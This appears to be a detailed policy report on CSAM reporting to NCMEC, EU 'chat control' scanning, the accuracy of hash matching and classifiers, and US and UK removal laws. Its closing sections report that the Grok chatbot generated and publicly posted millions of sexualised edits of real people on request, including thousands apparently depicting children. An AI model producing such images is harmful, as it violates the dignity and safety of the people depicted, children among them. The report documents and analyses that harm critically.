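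In April 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of this system based on interviews with 66 people from police forces, companies, NCMEC and elsewhere. Its central finding was that officers could not tell which reports would lead to someone who was abusing a child. Two reports might each describe a man sharing one picture, and only a search would show that one of the men had a victim at home. The study also found that companies left important fields blank and that NCMEC struggled to modernise its software, partly because it could not match technology companies' pay for engineers.

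Interviewees estimated that between 5% and 8% of American reports led to an arrest. That rate cannot hold for the whole country today, because more than two million reports in 2025 concerned users in the United States. Arrests for 5% of them would total more than 100,000, but the task forces have been making somewhat more than 10,000 a year. The estimates may describe only the cases that a task force took up.

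An invented example shows why ranking matters. A unit receives 200 reports a week, ten of which would lead to a child in danger, and has time to investigate 100. If it cannot tell the reports apart, it will reach about five of the ten children. If another 200 worthless reports arrive that look like the rest, it will reach two or three. But if the extra reports are easy to recognise as worthless, they do little harm. Amazon's million reports were probably less damaging to police than their number suggests, because they contained nothing anyone could have investigated.

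Reports that look plausible take up more time. Meta uses software to guess when a user who claims to be an adult is a child, and reports sexual conversations with that user (Meta, 2026). Officers told the company that its reports did not explain the guess well enough for a judge to approve a request for records. Meta rewrote the reports, included more of the conversation, and now labels cases in which the software's guess is the only evidence that the user is a child.

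The companies aren't responsible for all of the overload. In September 2025 Meta and NCMEC agreed on a new category for less serious sexual conversations, which would no longer go straight to the task forces. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC kept sending them there until January 2026, and correcting it cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%. Meta disclosed this while defending itself against criticism from NCMEC, but the figure is specific enough that NCMEC could easily have disputed it.

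### What German police found

Germany publishes a better account of what happens to these reports than the United States does. In a joint statement, its interior ministry, federal police and government commissioner on child sexual abuse said that the federal police received 205,728 NCMEC reports in 2024 (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 (52%) concerned something that could be a crime under German law.

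That share has stayed much the same as the number of reports has grown. The BKA received 55,635 such reports in 2020 and 180,287 in 2023. About half of the 2023 reports were relevant, according to a government answer published by the Bundestag (2025). Meister (2026), in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, found that more than 500 a day were still arriving in June 2026, about half of them relevant, even though the EU rule allowing companies to scan messages had lapsed in April.

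The irrelevant half, which critics often call "false reports", includes material that is legal in Germany but that American companies reported because it seemed illegal under American law or broke their own rules. It also includes mistakes by classifiers or moderators. The published totals do not separate the two, which matters because better software could fix only the mistakes.

Even among the relevant reports, many are not passed on. Holger Münch, the head of the federal police, said his officers passed cases to state police about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is about 8% of everything NCMEC sent, though some of the difference is harmless because several reports can concern the same person. Münch also said that police can currently identify a suspect from 75% of leads, and that this would rise to 95% if internet providers had to keep IP records for three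 months. His agency wants this power, and the rule would store data about everyone who uses the internet, but his forecast does suggest that some usable reports fail because IP records are missing.

### Children found through reports

Shehan told the Senate about a report the CyberTipline received in February 2026, which contained images of an infant boy being abused. NCMEC's analysts judged that the images were new, and data stored in the files pointed to a possible address in Louisiana. Within five hours of receiving this information from NCMEC, the state's investigators had identified the boy and arrested the offender. No other law discussed in this report has a clearer example of a child it protected.

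It is much harder to say how common such cases are. Since 2002, police have identified more than 36,000 children in abuse images with the help of NCMEC's victim identification programme, but the programme also works with images that officers seized in other investigations. Britain's National Crime Agency has said that its work with local police leads to around 800 arrests and 1,200 children safeguarded a month. That work relies heavily, but not entirely, on company reports. The German government says that a considerable share of the cases solved in Germany are based on NCMEC's reports. American police do not have to tell NCMEC what came of a referral, so nobody has a complete count for the United States.

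NCMEC argues that reporting should be broad because nobody can know in advance which reports matter. A man who shares one old picture may also have abused a child, and research on image offenders' past contact offences makes this plausible. NCMEC also says it could see little of the trafficking that took place until companies had to report it. In more than 800 of the enticement reports from 2025, an offender had travelled to meet a child.

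This is a good argument for reporting many kinds of conduct, but not for sending reports with no name, file or location. Such reports cannot lead police to a child, however many a company sends. NCMEC accepts this distinction. Its chief executive, DeLaune (2025), asked Congress to require "timely, substantive reports", and NCMEC now publishes a list of companies whose reports usually lack a location.

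### Attempts to improve the reports

Several of the problems the Stanford researchers described have since eased. Bundling has removed many duplicate reports. The REPORT Act let NCMEC store CSAM in the cloud and receive it electronically. Since January 2026, police have been able to upload seized images for identification instead of copying them to a drive and sending it by post. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had begun a project, expected to take several years, to modernise the reporting system and allow more precise answers about AI.

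The Senate inquiry seems to have had the fastest effect. In April 2026 Grassley wrote to eight companies that had sent 81% of the previous year's reports, and published NCMEC's complaints about each. In replies summarised in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, the companies promised changes such as adding phone numbers and combining duplicates. The committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026) reports that by August NCMEC thought all eight had significantly improved. Amazon now has people check its matches before it reports them. Grindr has resubmitted about 7,000 reports with better location data and promised to do the same for 54,000 more.

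Grassley's office wrote that summary of its own success, and it doesn't include the share of reports that police can now act on. Some of the progress also came earlier. Over 90% of the reports from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were originally unusable, and xAI resubmitted all of them after NCMEC complained to its sister company, X Corp. But the inquiry suggests that many of these defects were easy to fix and that companies had lacked a reason to fix them. Companies could stop making the effort when the committee loses interest, because the law still sets no minimum content for a report.

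Funding is the other unsolved problem. The REPORT Act required companies to report more but gave police no additional money to investigate those reports. NCMEC relies on Justice Department grants and on donors that include the companies it is supposed to criticise. Amazon gives it money and technology, and Meta helped pay for the software police use to receive reports. This support has not stopped NCMEC from publicly complaining about both companies. If Congress required fuller reports without paying for more investigators, police would have better leads but still too few people to follow them.

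## Scanning of private messages

American law leaves companies free to search their users' messages for CSAM. In the European Union they need special permission, because the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids monitoring messages without users' consent. A temporary exception has let companies scan for child sexual abuse for most of the time since 2021. The EU's institutions have spent more than four years negotiating a permanent law, the CSA Regulation, which its critics call "chat control".

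### The temporary exception

The directive did not originally cover messaging apps or webmail. On 21 December 2020 a new telecoms code brought them under the same confidentiality rules as telephone companies, so the scanning that some companies had done for years lost its legal basis. The EU responded in July 2021 with the interim regulation, which allows but does not require messaging providers to look for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) lists five companies that scan voluntarily: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app.

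The regulation was meant to be a stopgap. According to *Opinion 7/2026* (2026) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an independent EU watchdog, it was originally due to expire on 3 August 2024, but the EU extended it to 3 April 2026. In December 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed extending it again, to 3 April 2028.

The European Parliament voted against that extension in March 2026, and the exception lapsed on 3 April. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, put the extension back on the agenda, and it went through on 9 July by a procedure that ntv's *EU-Parlament stimmt nun doch für umstrittene Chatkontrolle* (2026) described as no less controversial than the scanning. The member states adopted it later that month. The exception now runs until April 2028, and end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal remain exempt from scanning, according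 to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

### What happened when the exception was missing

Companies have twice had to decide whether to scan without the exception, and their different choices make the two periods useful natural experiments.

In December 2020 Facebook stopped scanning messages in the EU, while Google, Microsoft and a few others continued. According to NCMEC, CyberTipline reports concerning the EU fell by 58% over the next 18 weeks. Facebook had been sending the great majority of the tipline's reports worldwide, so its decision to stop scanning almost certainly caused the fall. This is good evidence that scanning gives police reports they would not otherwise receive, but it does not show how many of the missing reports would have led to an arrest or to finding a child. Many would have led to neither, since about half of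 the reports that German police receive describe nothing criminal under German law.

The second gap lasted from 3 April 2026 until the July revival. Germany's federal police, the BKA, had warned of a "drastic decline" in leads. Meister published monthly figures from the German government and the BKA that showed only a slight fall. The BKA said the numbers regularly fluctuate and that it had so far found no concrete link between the fall and the end of the interim regulation.

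Meister concluded that the EU does not need a law permitting voluntary scanning. The figures give that claim some support, but they cannot show that scanning itself is useless, because most of it seems to have continued without the law. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap had announced that they would carry on, relying on other legal grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act or their own terms of service.

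| | From December 2020 | April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal exception | Missing | Missing |
| Scanning | Facebook stopped | Several large companies continued |
| Reports | EU-related reports fell by 58% in 18 weeks | German police found no concrete link |
| What the case tests | Whether scanning produces reports | Whether companies need the exception in order to scan |

The 2026 evidence is limited even on whether a law is needed. The gap lasted only about three months, and companies may have taken a legal risk they would not accept for years. Smaller companies with fewer lawyers may have behaved differently. NCMEC's reports also include public posts and stored files, which the exception never covered, so some of the German reports would have kept arriving even if every company had stopped scanning messages.

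### How often a flag is correct

Whether scanning is worthwhile also depends on how many innocent people's messages it flags. Statisticians call the share of flags that are correct the positive predictive value, or PPV:

PPV = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here *p* is the prevalence, the share of scanned items that are unlawful. The sensitivity, *s*, is the share of unlawful items that the software flags, and the false-positive rate, *f*, is the share of lawful items that it flags. The fraction divides correct flags by all flags.

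As a hypothetical example, suppose a company scans a billion images, of which 10,000 (1 in 100,000) are unlawful. Software with a sensitivity of 90% finds 9,000 of them and misses 1,000. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also flags about a million lawful images, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged images are unlawful.

The result changes enormously with the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
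|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,000 | About 10 million | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9,000 | About 1 million | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | About 100,000 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9,000 | About 10,000 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 9,000 | About 1,000 | 90% |

For most flags to be correct, the software must wrongly flag fewer than about nine lawful images in a million. The phrase "error rate" causes confusion because it can mean either the share of lawful images that are wrongly flagged or the share of flags that are wrong. In the second row of the table, the first is 0.1% and the second is 99%.

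Hash matching can be as accurate as the bottom row of the table, or much more accurate. Hany Farid, who helped develop the widely used image-matching system PhotoDNA, has put its false-positive rate at about one in 50 billion. At that rate, a scan of a billion images would probably produce no false matches. But the rate depends on how the company sets up the system, as Amazon's mostly mistaken reports showed. Even a correct match proves only that a file resembles one on the list, so the list has to be accurate too.

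Classifiers are much more likely to fall in the upper rows. A company can make a classifier flag fewer lawful images by requiring a higher score before it flags an image, but it will miss more unlawful ones. If cutting the false-positive rate to 0.001% also reduced sensitivity to 50%, the classifier would miss half of the unlawful images. It would produce 5,000 true flags and about 10,000 false ones, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

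Human review can stop most false flags from reaching the police. At 30 seconds each, checking the million or so flags in the original example would take about 8,400 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. A large company could easily afford that. People would still lose privacy, because strangers would look at about a million lawful private pictures. Many would probably be pictures that people least want strangers to see, such as family photographs of children in the bath or nude pictures that adults had sent each other.

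Another way to improve accuracy is to scan only accounts that are more likely to contain unlawful images. If a company scanned only a group of accounts in which 1 image in 1,000 was unlawful, about 47% of the images flagged by the original software, with its false-positive rate of 0.1%, would be unlawful, instead of 0.9%. This is a statistical argument for targeted searches, separate from the legal one. However, a search limited to suspects cannot find offenders whom nobody suspects, and finding them is a main purpose of scanning.

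### The Commission's evaluation and the privacy objections

Real figures for prevalence, sensitivity and false positives would settle much of this argument. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (27 November 2025) evaluated how the interim regulation had worked in practice. The exception had by then been in force for more than four years, but the Commission conceded that the available data could not show definitively whether the regulation balanced fighting these crimes and protecting children's rights with safeguarding users' rights.

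The EDPS noted this admission "with serious concern" and added that providers had given no information on whether they used up-to-date technology in the least intrusive way, or had assessed the effects on data protection before they started scanning. This lack of evidence does not show that scanning is disproportionate. But the companies hold most of the relevant data, and the EU has renewed their permission twice without obtaining enough of it to settle the question.

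The EDPS accepts that fighting child sexual abuse is a legitimate aim and does not call for an end to all scanning. One of its objections is that the interim regulation lifts the confidentiality rule without supplying a legal ground for using personal data, which the EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, requires. Providers have relied on at least three different grounds, two of which look weak after a 2023 judgment against Meta. The EU's Court of Justice held that a social network cannot invoke the protection of someone's life in a purely abstract and preventive way. It also held that collecting data to share with the police is not, in principle, a legitimate interest of a commercial company. The EDPS therefore wants legislators to define detection in law as a task in the public interest.

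Its other main objection is that the regulation requires strict necessity and proportionality only in general terms and leaves providers free to decide how much to scan. It suggests limiting detection to a subset of communications chosen by criteria set in law. Providers could first use traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when, to select messages more likely to contain abuse, and then scan the content of only those. A larger share of the scanned messages would then contain abuse, so a larger share of the flags would be correct. Companies would still analyse the traffic data of people they had no reason to suspect, so this would reduce the intrusion without removing it.

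The EDPS is most critical of scanning text for signs of grooming, which it considers disproportionate even if the software looks only for particular indicators. It has similar concerns about classifiers for new CSAM because they are probabilistic and make more mistakes. In 2024 it also warned that detection software might flag sexual images made and shared consensually.

Child-protection bodies reply that these objections should not apply to every kind of scanning. In November 2025 the IWF defended hash matching, arguing that it works, that it respects users' privacy and that companies already rely on it, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The IWF has a good case on accuracy if companies set sensible matching thresholds. Privacy advocates can still object that software checks everyone's messages, even if it almost never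 flags an innocent person.

A coalition of child-rights advocates, quoted by the children's network Eurochild in December 2025, went further and asked for a permanent legal basis for detecting every form of abuse, including grooming. Software detects known images most accurately, but the abuse they show may have ended decades ago. New images and grooming conversations are more likely to lead police to a child who is in danger now, like the boy investigators found in Louisiana, but software recognises them less reliably. Limiting detection to known images would spare many innocent people from being wrongly flagged, but police would lose some of their most valuable leads.

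Better data may be available in time for the next decision. According to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), from 1 February 2027 providers that use the exception must publish statistics on their matches, error rates and false positives. These statistics will be useful only if they separate hash matching from classifiers and include the number of items each company scanned. An error rate based only on successful appeals would be too low, because some people who are wrongly flagged never appeal. The Commission's next evaluation is due in February 2028, only about two months before the exception expires.

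### The 2022 proposal and the current deadlock

The Commission's proposal for a permanent CSA Regulation, published in May 2022, would have made some scanning compulsory. If a national authority found a significant risk of abuse on a service, it could ask a court or an independent administrative authority to issue a "detection order". The company would have had to scan all or part of the service for CSAM for up to two years, or for grooming for up to one year. An order would have applied to a service, so it could have covered millions of users whom nobody suspected of anything. The proposal also covered end-to-end encrypted messages, which companies could have checked through client-side scanning (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

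Parliament rejected that approach in 2023. It wanted detection orders to be a last resort, limited in time and approved by a judicial authority. The member states, which negotiate through the Council, took until November 2025 to agree on a position. They dropped compulsory scanning and proposed to make the interim regulation permanent. Critics doubted that scanning would stay voluntary. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes the writer Ken Macon, who argued that the rules would reward services that scanned and penalise those that did not.

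*Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes a dispute in which the Council wants to let companies choose to scan everyone's messages, while Parliament, although more worried about surveillance, wants to require them to scan suspects' messages.

| | Commission, 2022 | Council, late 2026 | Parliament, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is scanning compulsory? | Yes, under a detection order | No | Yes, under a targeted order |
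| Whose messages? | All users of the service, or of part of it | All users, if the company chooses | Specific suspects |
| What material? | Known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming | Governments disagree | Known CSAM |
| Who approves it? | A court or independent authority | The company decides | A judge |
| End-to-end encrypted messages | Included | Provisionally excluded | Excluded |

On 29 September 2026 negotiators from the Commission, Council and Parliament met for the sixth time and again failed to agree on private chats, as Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). The Council's Irish presidency wrote afterwards that it had no mandate to accept the targeted orders that Parliament wanted for private messages. According to Alexandersson, a Swedish campaigner against the proposal, some governments opposed orders aimed at specific users and others opposed orders that would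 lead to indiscriminate scanning. Some might accept safeguards on voluntary scanning, such as advance search plans and later review, if these did not delay the scanning.

According to anoni.net's summary of a leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November, at least nine governments wanted companies to be able to look for known CSAM, new CSAM and grooming. Several others would include new CSAM but not grooming, and some wanted only known material. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. The Commission's representative argued that legal uncertainty keeps some providers from scanning at scale across the EU, which is a reasonable argument for a clear law even if the largest companies would scan without one. Spain's representative mentioned that civil society groups had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. That example is weaker, because outside groups could presumably find those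 videos without access to private messages.

The Irish presidency blamed the deadlock on "hardline" negotiators in Parliament and considered approaching the leaders of the political groups instead. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that Parliament was unyielding because any text permitting mass surveillance would be unlawful and fail in court. This is a prediction, since the Court of Justice has not ruled on the interim regulation, but the EDPS's objections suggest that it is credible.

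On 2 December 2026 the member states' ambassadors met to discuss a new negotiating mandate. The day before, Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigns against the law, predicted in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that they would approve one. He also publicised an open letter in which nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. No result of the meeting was publicly known by 5 December.

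Leaked drafts show what the negotiators may have discussed. *The EU is sneaking mass surveillance through the backdoor* (Fazi, 2026) describes a proposed deal between the Irish presidency and Javier Zarzalejos, Parliament's lead negotiator. It would let an independent administrative authority order a provider to scan all its users' messages without going to court. Reuter reports that a deal might combine broader detection orders with permanent voluntary scanning. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, arguing that doing both mass surveillance and targeted measures is not a compromise between them. His description is partisan, but the combination would give the Council the voluntary scanning it wants and drop a condition Parliament considers essential, that scanning be limited to suspects.

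The negotiators planned to meet again on 8 December and hoped to finish then. If they fail, voluntary scanning remains legal until April 2028, which reduces the pressure on the Council to give way. Lithuania takes over the presidency in January 2027. An unnamed source in Brussels, whom Alexandersson (2026) describes in *Chat Control* as usually well informed, reports that Lithuania has said it will not put any effort into the law.

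### Scanning before encryption

By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave end-to-end encrypted messages out of the law. In late November the Irish presidency proposed deleting the clause that explicitly protects these messages from voluntary scanning, according to a German Bar Association warning reported by Reuter. The association fears that this would open the way to client-side scanning, in which a device checks messages before encrypting them. Fazi says that the leaked deal would still exclude encrypted communications but would not rule out such checks. A government could then truthfully say that it had left encryption alone, even if every phone scanned its user's messages.

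The risks of client-side scanning depend on its form. The IWF's preferred version, upload prevention, would block known CSAM. If it did not report matches, a false match would do little more than stop the sender's upload, but police would gain no lead. A version that reported matches could help police find offenders, but a false match could expose an innocent person to investigation. A version that used a classifier would have the same problem with rare material as a classifier on a company's server.

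The main objection to hash matching is therefore to the scanning itself rather than to false flags. Cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that client-side scanning is in practice bulk interception spread across everyone's devices, as anoni.net notes. Once the software is installed, a government could demand that the company add other material to the list, and users might have no way to check what the list contained. The software might also give attackers a new way into the device. Phones already run software that their owners cannot inspect, such as spam filters and virus scanners, as supporters can point out, but those programs normally run for the owner's benefit, whereas scanning that reports its results is done for somebody else. The EDPS warns that such scanning could substantially weaken the confidentiality of communications.

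Apple's experience shows how hard these objections are to resolve. In August 2021 the company announced that iPhones would compare photographs with hashes of known CSAM before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The plan did not cover messages. Apple's staff could have reviewed the matching photographs only after an account had about 30 of them. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

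A threshold of this kind can make hash matching very accurate. If the software wrongly matched one picture in a million and its errors were independent, someone with 10,000 innocent photographs would have about a 1% chance of one false match and almost no chance of 30. The errors might not be independent, since one person's photographs often resemble each other. The threshold would also have left an offender with 20 known images undetected, and the system could not recognise new images.

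Critics objected despite the low predicted error rate, mainly because they worried that governments would make Apple search for other things. Within weeks, researchers had also produced different images with the same hash, which raised doubts about the matching software. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. It later said that scanning everyone's private files could create new weaknesses for data thieves to exploit and lead to demands for broader surveillance.

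Apple kept a separate feature, Communication Safety, which warns children when they receive or try to send nude pictures. Tsai wondered whether this would satisfy the Council's proposed rules. A reader answered that it probably would not, because the EU law is meant to catch adults who share CSAM, not to protect children from nudity. The feature may still prevent some harm without reporting anyone.

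India has tried to make encrypted messages traceable without having companies scan them. Its 2021 rules require large messaging services to be able to identify who first sent a message if a court or another competent authority orders it. Authorities may use this power only for serious offences, including some involving CSAM, and only if less intrusive means would not work. Tracing can help police once they know about a message, but it does not help them discover CSAM.

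In the United Kingdom, the Online Safety Act 2023 already allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a service to use accredited technology to find CSAM in private messages as well as public posts. Ofcom must first obtain a report from a skilled person, and the technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy. WhatsApp and Signal said during the debate that they would rather leave the country than weaken their encryption. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom could require scanning only where it was technically feasible. Ofcom has not used the power.

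The British approach at least requires somebody to test the technology before imposing it on users. Those tests will need to reflect how rare CSAM is in ordinary messages. If half of the test images were unlawful, software with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would be right in 99.9% of its flags. On the billion images in the earlier example, 99% of its flags would be wrong.

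## Removal duties and platform liability

A removal law applies once an image is online. Someone notifies the platform, which checks the complaint and deletes the file, and a regulator or court can penalise the platform if it doesn't. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act relies on the victim to start this process. Britain's Online Safety Act also requires services to reduce the risk of such images appearing. Two bills in the US Congress would make it easier for victims to sue.

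### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act became law in May 2025 and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the Act applies broadly to websites, apps and other services that give users a forum for their own content. It covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Mai and colleagues note that the Act protects children only if they are identifiable, so it does not cover a wholly synthetic image.

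A valid request needs a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement of the requester's good-faith belief that it was published without consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The word "identical" limits this duty, because a cropped or recompressed copy is a different file. Perceptual hashing would catch many such copies, but the Act does not clearly require it. The duty also covers only the platform that received the request, so a victim whose picture is on ten sites has to write to all ten, and has to send new requests if someone makes another fake from the same photograph.

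The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has enforced these duties since 19 May 2026. Platforms can face civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, and victims can report those that fail to act through a website, according to the FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026). The agency started by sending reminders to large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, as ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act* (2026) reported. It also sent warning letters to 12 nudification companies that appeared to have no removal process, but told them the letters were not a formal finding that they had broken the law.

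Those letters show a limit of the Act. A nudification company could add a removal form, answer every request within 48 hours and keep selling fake nudes. Its customers may also keep the pictures to themselves or share them in a group chat, where the girl pictured cannot see them and so cannot ask anyone to delete them.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no strong check on false notices. American copyright law lets a user contest a removal and makes people who knowingly misrepresent their claims liable for damages, but the Act has neither safeguard. It also protects a platform from liability for removing an image in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful.

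This gives platforms more reason to delete a reported picture than to keep it. Suppose wrongly deleting a lawful picture costs a platform $10 (an invented figure) in staff time and annoyed users. If ignoring a valid request were certain to cost $53,088, the platform would save money by deleting any picture with more than about a 1 in 5,300 chance of being covered by the law. If the FTC caught only one violation in 100, the threshold would still be about 1 in 53. A careful platform will check requests more closely than this calculation justifies, but the law does little to reward it.

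Experience with copyright suggests that bad notices will be common. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) found that nearly a third of a sample of automated copyright notices were questionable, despite copyright law's safeguards. Most of those notices came from companies protecting their catalogues, so the rate may be quite different for people reporting intimate pictures of themselves. There is no published estimate of the rate under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

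### Duties and fines in Britain

Since 17 March 2025, the Online Safety Act has required services where users share content to take proportionate measures to stop people encountering CSAM, to minimise how long it stays up, and to take it down swiftly once they know about it. The Act sets no fixed number of hours for removal. Each service must also assess its risk in writing. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, it can ask a court to cut off a service's payments and advertising or block British users' access to it.

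Ofcom targeted file-sharing services early because offenders use them heavily. Its code of practice recommends that every such service at high risk of hosting CSAM, however small, use perceptual hash matching. Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025) and *Mega's compliance assurances in respect of Transfer.it* (2026) together report the outcomes for 11 services. Four kept operating in Britain and confirmed that they had installed hash matching or taken steps to do so. Six became unavailable to British users, and two of those seem to have closed altogether. One case was still open in July 2026.

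The four services are the best evidence that the Act can make a service safer, because they responded within months after Ofcom raised their lack of hash matching. None of them paid a fine. Ofcom's updates do not give the number of images the software has since blocked, so the benefit to survivors is likely but unmeasured.

The open case went much more slowly. Ofcom first asked the image host for information in April 2025 and fined it £20,000 in December for ignoring two requests, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into the provider of Im.ge and its compliance with duties* (2025). The company produced a risk assessment in March 2026, almost a year after the legal deadline, and Ofcom provisionally found it inadequate. Ofcom had not yet decided whether the company had failed to deal with CSAM.

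By October 2026, Ofcom had issued 31 fines under the Act to 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, told a House of Lords committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* that only two providers had paid, a combined £135,000, or less than 2% of the total. Much of the amount fined had little to do with CSAM. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a £1.35 million fine over age checks on pornography, and the £520,000 in penalties reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications published confirmation decision against 4chan* (2026) covered failures on both illegal content and children's safety.

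Ofcom has mostly pursued small foreign services, and Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay their fines. But Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a service just because it has not paid a fine. It has to show that a breach is continuing, so a site can shut out British users when Ofcom investigates and readmit them later. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom seek an order in advance against such sites and require urgent action without waiting for a court.

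The next cases may be better tests of the law. In April 2026 Ofcom began investigating whether Telegram, a large messaging service, had failed to meet its duties on CSAM, based on evidence from Ofcom's own checks and from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (*Ofcom's Investigation into the provider of Telegram and its compliance with duties (2026)*). In November Ofcom announced stronger rules that extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

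### What Grok produced

The hardest test of both countries' laws so far began on 29 December 2025. X, Elon Musk's social network, let users edit photographs with Grok, a chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Users could reply to a stranger's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the edited image publicly.

The New York Times (2026) was one of two groups that estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted. It used one AI model to pick out images of women among 525,000 that Grok had posted in the first week of January, and another to judge which were sexual. Journalists then checked a selection by hand. The newspaper concluded that Grok had posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

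The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 images in the sample as sexualised and found that 101 of those appeared to show children.

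The figure of 23,000 is a fairly sound estimate of what CCDH was counting. With 101 cases, sampling error alone would put the true number between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. But it is hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 16 or 19, and CCDH's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear or underwear. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* noted that CCDH also did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. Some of the 23,000 images were probably CSAM under English or American law and many probably were not, but nobody has published a count that separates them.

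### How quickly the law and the company responded

| Date | Event | Days after launch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches the editing feature | 0 |
| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom asks X for an explanation | 7 |
| 9 January | X limits the feature to paying users | 11 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | 14 |
| 14 January | X adds technical limits on undressing people | 16 |
| 3 February | Ofcom confirms that it cannot investigate xAI | 36 |
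| 19 May | The US 48-hour rule takes effect | 141 |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation, with no decision yet | 289 |

Several laws already applied to the people who requested the pictures. England banned making or sharing indecent pseudo-photographs of children, and sharing intimate images of adults without their consent. Parliament had also banned creating such images of adults, but ministers had not yet brought that offence into force. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act had made it a crime since May 2025 to publish intimate images without consent, and federal CSAM law covered sexually explicit images of identifiable children. A picture of a child in a bikini would often not be explicit enough to fall under the CSAM law.

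The laws on companies had larger gaps. The American removal duty would not take effect for another four months. Ofcom could investigate X as a social network, but the Online Safety Act limits its power over images that people create with a standalone chatbot, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reported. The Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the web or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. The same fake could therefore fall under the Act when Grok posted it on X but not when Grok's own app delivered it privately. The EU has since banned generators that lack reasonable safeguards against CSAM.

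X changed the feature before any regulator had ruled against it. It first limited the feature to paying users. Later, it stopped edits that put real people in revealing clothes and blocked the feature in places where such images were illegal. The standalone Grok app reportedly kept undressing people in images after X had restricted its own version (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*).

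It is hard to tell which pressure worked. In those two weeks X faced a public outcry, Ofcom's deadline and, as SpaceDaily reported, bans on Grok in several countries. Ofcom's power to fine X up to 10% of its revenue may have made the regulator's questions harder to ignore. But a country that blocks a service harms it immediately, whereas Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision nine months later. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) does report one smaller result of the investigation. Ofcom found that some accounts without age verification could reach pornography on X under certain conditions, and X fixed this.

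A 48-hour removal rule would have helped some of the victims but could not have contained an event of this size. At the average rate CCDH reported, Grok made about 4,200 sexualised images of children every 48 hours. Each child or parent would have had to find the picture and send a request while Grok was producing more. Changing the feature did much more than deleting individual pictures could have.

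### The survivor's suit against xAI

In August 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued over images that she alleges Grok made of her. When she was a preschooler, a man raped her, filmed it and distributed the recordings. Her complaint, described in *When “Virtual” Abuse Has Real Victims* (Jankowicz, 2026), alleges that the recordings ended up in Grok and that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified AI-generated CSAM depicting her. It also alleges that public posts on X and Grok's own output become training data by default, so an abusive image posted on X could help Grok make others.

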